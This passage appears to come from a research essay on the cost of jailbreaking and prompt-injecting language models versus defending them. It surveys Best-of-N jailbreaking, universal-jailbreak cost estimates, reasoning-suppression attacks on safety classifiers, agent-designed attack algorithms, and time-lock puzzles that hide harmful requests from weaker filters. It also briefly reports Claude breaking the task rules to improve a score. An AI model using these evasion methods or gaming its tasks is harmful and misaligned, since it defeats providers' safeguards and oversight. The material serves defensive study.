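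The defense adds $23,040 to the attacker's cost for one search and 9 cents to the provider's cost for each ordinary request. The provider spends the same extra amount after 256,000 requests, or about six hours. The two amounts match at that point for any value of m, because the defense raises the cost per query equally for both sides. The provider pays more than the attacker whenever it serves more ordinary requests between searches than the attacker sends queries in one search.

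The defense costs the provider $90,000 a day. Running it only on suspicious requests would cut that to $4,950 if they made up 5.5% of traffic, the share that Anthropic's probe passed on to a second classifier. Test-Time Safety Alignment also saves money by searching only when the first answer looks harmful. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) surveyed 41 works on defenses for AI agents and found that 33 needed computation beyond the agent's own.

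The table shows how the attacker's break-even point changes. In the third row, the attacker has no private copy and has to search on the live service, which bans each account after 100 search queries. The attacker needs 2,560 accounts at $20 each, which costs $51,200.

| Situation | Cost of search | Uses to break even | Days to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | $2,560 | 26 | 2.6 |
| Tenfold defense | $25,600 | 256 | 25.6 |
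| No defense, accounts banned after 100 queries | $53,760 | 538 | 53.8 |
| Tenfold defense, but the search takes 50 queries | $5 | 1 | Less than 1 |

Banning accounts raises the attacker's costs more than the tenfold defense does, and it hardly affects ordinary users if the provider rarely bans them by mistake.

Patching works well alongside a defense that raises the search cost. If the provider blocks the prompt after two weeks, the attacker has earned $14,000, which leaves a profit of $11,440 without the defense and a loss of $11,600 with it. But if ten people share the prompt and each uses it ten times a day, they recover the $25,600 search cost in less than three days, so the provider has to patch ten times as fast.

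A patch also achieves little if the attacker has other prompts ready. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tested this by removing the 60 most effective jailbreaks from a collection and leaving the ten least effective. Programs that learned which of the ten to use still succeeded about 50% of the time on average across 15 models, compared with about 20% for choosing at random.

The last row of the table is the most worrying for defenders. Many of the searches by Nasr and colleagues succeeded within 50 queries, so their total cost would still be tiny if each query cost ten times as much. A defense that relies on expense has to make the search take many more queries.

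### What a jailbreak costs

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models, using a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques. For Grok 4.5, finding a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks cost $24, and finding one that worked in every field tested cost $58. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with this toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

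If each use of a jailbreak is worth $100 to an attacker, the first use would recover a cost of $24, and 140 uses would recover a cost of $14,000. These costs assume an attacker who puts in little effort. On some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. A different method may also be cheaper. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol that got it to help with cyberattacks. An attacker who needs only one capable model will choose the one that costs least to break.

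The effort needed to jailbreak a model can rise quickly when developers invest in safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks*, by Davies, reports that the time the UK AI Security Institute needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although its testers still broke every model. The effort also depends on the subject. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, while those for other harmful content took 10 minutes. *Risk Under Pressure*, which measures attackers' effort in computing operations, found up to a fivefold difference between kinds of harm within a single model. The average effort for a model can therefore be much higher than the effort needed to cause a particular harm.

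### More attempts

The simplest way for an attacker to spend more is to keep trying. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly scrambled, capitalized and altered the letters of harmful requests until a model complied. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, a run with 100 attempts per request cost $9 and succeeded on 50% of requests. They checked the answers flagged by a judge by hand, which removes many false alarms, but they counted an incomplete answer as a success if it contained relevant information.

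The results roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b),

where N is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants for each model. The two rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet give a b of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides −log(ASR) by about 1.9. The formula then predicts a success rate of 62% after 1,000 attempts and 88% after 100,000. Reaching 88% would therefore cost ten times as much in total as reaching 78%.

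Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate after 7,200 or 10,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. For the models that were easiest to break, the predictions were consistently too low. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) offers a likely reason. In tests on five small open models, the exponent b drifted upwards as attempts increased, so the attacker's failure rate fell faster than a fixed power law predicts. A provider that extrapolates from a small test would then underestimate a persistent attacker. Most of Biroli's attempts added noise to the embeddings, which a chatbot's users can't do, but the same pattern appeared in attempts that altered letters instead.

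*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the number of attempts means little unless the attempts differ. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, sending that prompt 100 times amounts to one attempt.

Prompts found this way are also less reusable than the break-even example assumes. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, they got a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. At that rate, the attacker in the example would need five tries per use on average, which would cost only 5 or 50 cents. Combining the attack with a long series of examples of a model complying reduced the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274.

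### When both sides spend more

Developers can also do the computation for defense once, by training the model to resist attacks. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this helps, using models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights. Most of the tests used classifiers, such as spam filters, because it is easy to tell when an attack on a classifier has worked. The defender used computation for adversarial training, and the attacker used it for GCG and similar searches.

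On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. But at every model size, attacks succeeded more often when both sides doubled their computation. If D is the computation spent on training and A is what the attacker needs to reach a fixed success rate, the results fit

A = k × D^s,

with s below 1. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would only double the attacker's costs.

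Larger models had a higher k, so they took more compute to attack for the same amount of training. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more compute than defending it. But without adversarial training, size didn't reliably help, and a spam filter with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one about 50 times smaller. Training against suffixes also didn't reliably protect models of any size when the attacker put the text at the start of the prompt instead.

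Even with s below 1, training has an advantage over a per-input defense because the developer can spread the cost of training over every later request. In the break-even example, the tenfold defense costs $90,000 every day, so even an expensive training run could easily be cheaper for a provider with that much traffic.

### Longer reasoning as a defense

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a provider can have them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether more reasoning makes o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack, without training them against the attacks. In one test, the models had to solve a math problem and ignore a marked section of the prompt, which the attacker used to try to make them answer 42 or give a slightly wrong result. With more reasoning,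 the attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero. The same happened with most instructions planted in web pages.

Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five reasoning levels without knowing which level they faced. The last row shows, for each level, how often prompts that had worked at the other levels also worked there.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
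| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level of reasoning about doubled the attackers' work, but one person can easily make 23 attempts in an afternoon. Unlike most per-input defenses, longer reasoning also improves ordinary answers, so the provider may be willing to pay for it anyway.

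More reasoning didn't help when the rules were ambiguous. At every reasoning level, an attacking program could usually succeed within a few tries by rewording a harmful request to look innocent. Zaremba and colleagues blame the automatic judge, which counted answers as harmful even though OpenAI's policies may have allowed them. That is plausible, but information can be useful to an attacker even if the policies allow it.

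Reasoning also gives attackers something new to target. Zaremba and colleagues found a "Think Less" attack that makes a model cut its reasoning short, which worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. A provider can watch for unusually short reasoning. However, the 5% of cases with the most reasoning also tended to be more vulnerable than typical ones. The model sometimes gets stuck in an unproductive loop, and an attacker who could cause this would also run up the provider's costs.

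*Claudini* (2026) took the idea of suppressing reasoning further by attacking GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons about whether a text breaks a safety policy. Optimized suffixes made the model skip its reasoning and classify harmful requests as safe, with success rates of up to 80% on 40 test requests.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated OpenAI's experiment on 12 open models, using 100 to 16,000 tokens of reasoning. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions with the least reasoning and 75% with the most, a gain of 40 points for up to 160 times as much reasoning. The instructions came from a fixed dataset, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better. The extra reasoning made little difference against harmful requests, of which Qwen3-8B refused about 70% at every length.

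The effect reversed when Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning itself. For R1-Qwen-14B, the share of reasoning that stayed free of the injected task fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning got longer. Each extra token gives the model another chance to write something it shouldn't. This matters much more when an attacker can read a password in the reasoning than when the model mentions an injected instruction and then ignores it. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because some models use tools while they reason and could carry out an injected action before giving an answer.

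*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust, for example after adversarial training. Reasoning therefore seems to complement training rather than replace it. Reasoning didn't protect GLM-5.3-Flash, a reasoning model, from the automated attack IHO.

### AI agents that design attacks

Before an attacker can run a search, someone has to work out how to attack the particular defense. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people had to do this by hand. A specialist's time can easily cost more than the computation. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do the work instead, using 51 implementations of image defenses from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a course. An agent received a defense's code and had to write a program that altered 1,000 images. The agent succeeded if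 the altered images reduced the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original value.

In the March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the research defenses, breaking 11 of the 51. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course defenses but only 13% of the research ones. Running it cost about 51 cents per defense, or roughly $4 per research defense broken. The agents often failed before they could attack anything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defenses running in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the programming library TensorFlow. *AutoAdvExBench* reports 30% for Claude Opus 4 and 37% for a combination of agents in a later version. Those models are old too, so today's agents would probably do much better.

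*Claudini* had agents design general attack algorithms instead of attacking one defense at a time. Claude Opus 4.6 received the code and results of 33 existing methods. It then went through about 100 rounds of proposing a new method, testing it and studying the outcome, without human help. The task was to make three small models output random sequences of tokens. The best resulting algorithm was then used on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, which the agent had never worked on. It made the model print the attacker's word in all 50 test cases. The best earlier method succeeded in 82% of cases, even after automatic tuning.

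Each of these attacks could use up to 10^18 computing operations. At an assumed 10^14 useful operations per second, that takes less than three processor-hours and costs about $6 at the earlier rental price. The agent has to design the algorithm only once, because the same algorithm works on other models. Attackers don't depend on Claude either, since the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 designed an equally successful algorithm.

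The agents had few new ideas and mostly combined and tuned existing methods. They did much worse when they started with only GCG. Claude also began to cheat when it ran out of improvements, for instance by making the suffix longer than the rules allowed. The algorithms need the target's weights, so they can't attack a closed model directly.

*AutoDojo* (2026) automates adaptive prompt injection without using the model's weights. It tested five defenses that had stopped nearly all static attacks on an assistant built on GPT-4o mini, and its attacks had some success against all but Progent, which restricts the actions an assistant may take. But *APEX* (2026) reports that AutoDojo barely improved on the original attacks when the assistant used the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A defense may therefore survive an automated attack only because that attack works poorly on the model.

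Automation can improve defenses too. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), a program revises the safeguards around an assistant after each failure. These defenses did better than hand-written ones against static attacks and largely held up in two adaptive settings, although a version that only checks the assistant's actions did worse in the adaptive settings. A tougher test would be to have agents like those in *Claudini* design new attacks against the finished defenses.

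So far, agents seem to have helped attackers more than defenders. A program can immediately check whether an attack worked, so agents can easily improve attacks automatically. A defender has to stop attacks that nobody has tried yet and keep ordinary tasks working, and both are harder to score. But developers can run the same agents before release, with full access to the model, including weights that outsiders may never see. *Claudini* argues that any new defense should have to survive this kind of test.

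### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A provider that wants to keep costs down will choose a filter that needs much less computation than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that an attacker can sometimes exploit this difference. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which seal a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a fixed amount of computation that extra processors can't speed up.

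In the best-known design, the sender multiplies two secret primes p and q to get N. Whoever opens the puzzle has to compute

2^(2^t) mod N,

which takes t squarings, one after another. The sender knows p and q and can first reduce the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1), which makes the calculation quick. Sealing a message is therefore cheap and opening it is expensive.

Suppose opening a puzzle takes a million squarings, the model has time for all of them and the filter has time for 10,000. The attacker seals a harmful request, and the model opens it and answers. The filter can't open it, so it can't distinguish it from a sealed harmless request. For any filter F with too little computation,

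|Pr[F blocks a harmful prompt] − Pr[F blocks a harmless prompt]| ≤ ε,

where ε is negligibly small. A filter that blocks 99% of these harmful prompts will also block about 99% of the matching harmless ones. Refusing everything that looks like a puzzle doesn't help, because Ball and colleagues construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell from benign ones.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. For the squaring design, this means factoring N is hard and nobody can find a substantially faster way to do the repeated squaring. Most cryptographers believe this, but nobody has proved it. A second theorem, also based on cryptographic assumptions, describes a setting in which filtering the model's answers is intractable too.

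Ball and colleagues prove that models with this weakness exist, but they don't show that any commercial model has it. A real model would have to unpack the request reliably, and a million squarings of very large numbers is too much to write out in text, although a model that can run code might manage it. A simple cipher may be enough to get past a small filter, but the theorem isn't needed to explain that.

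The theorem also doesn't apply to a filter that has as much computation as the model or that reads the model's activations. The probes at Anthropic and Google read activations, so they can use little computation and still benefit from the model's own decoding, although Google's probe missed many attacks disguised as stories. Nor does the theorem apply to systems that limit what an assistant can do regardless of what it reads.

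Attackers have rarely needed anything this elaborate. Plain-English injections got past the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested, even though the detectors had more than enough computation to process them.
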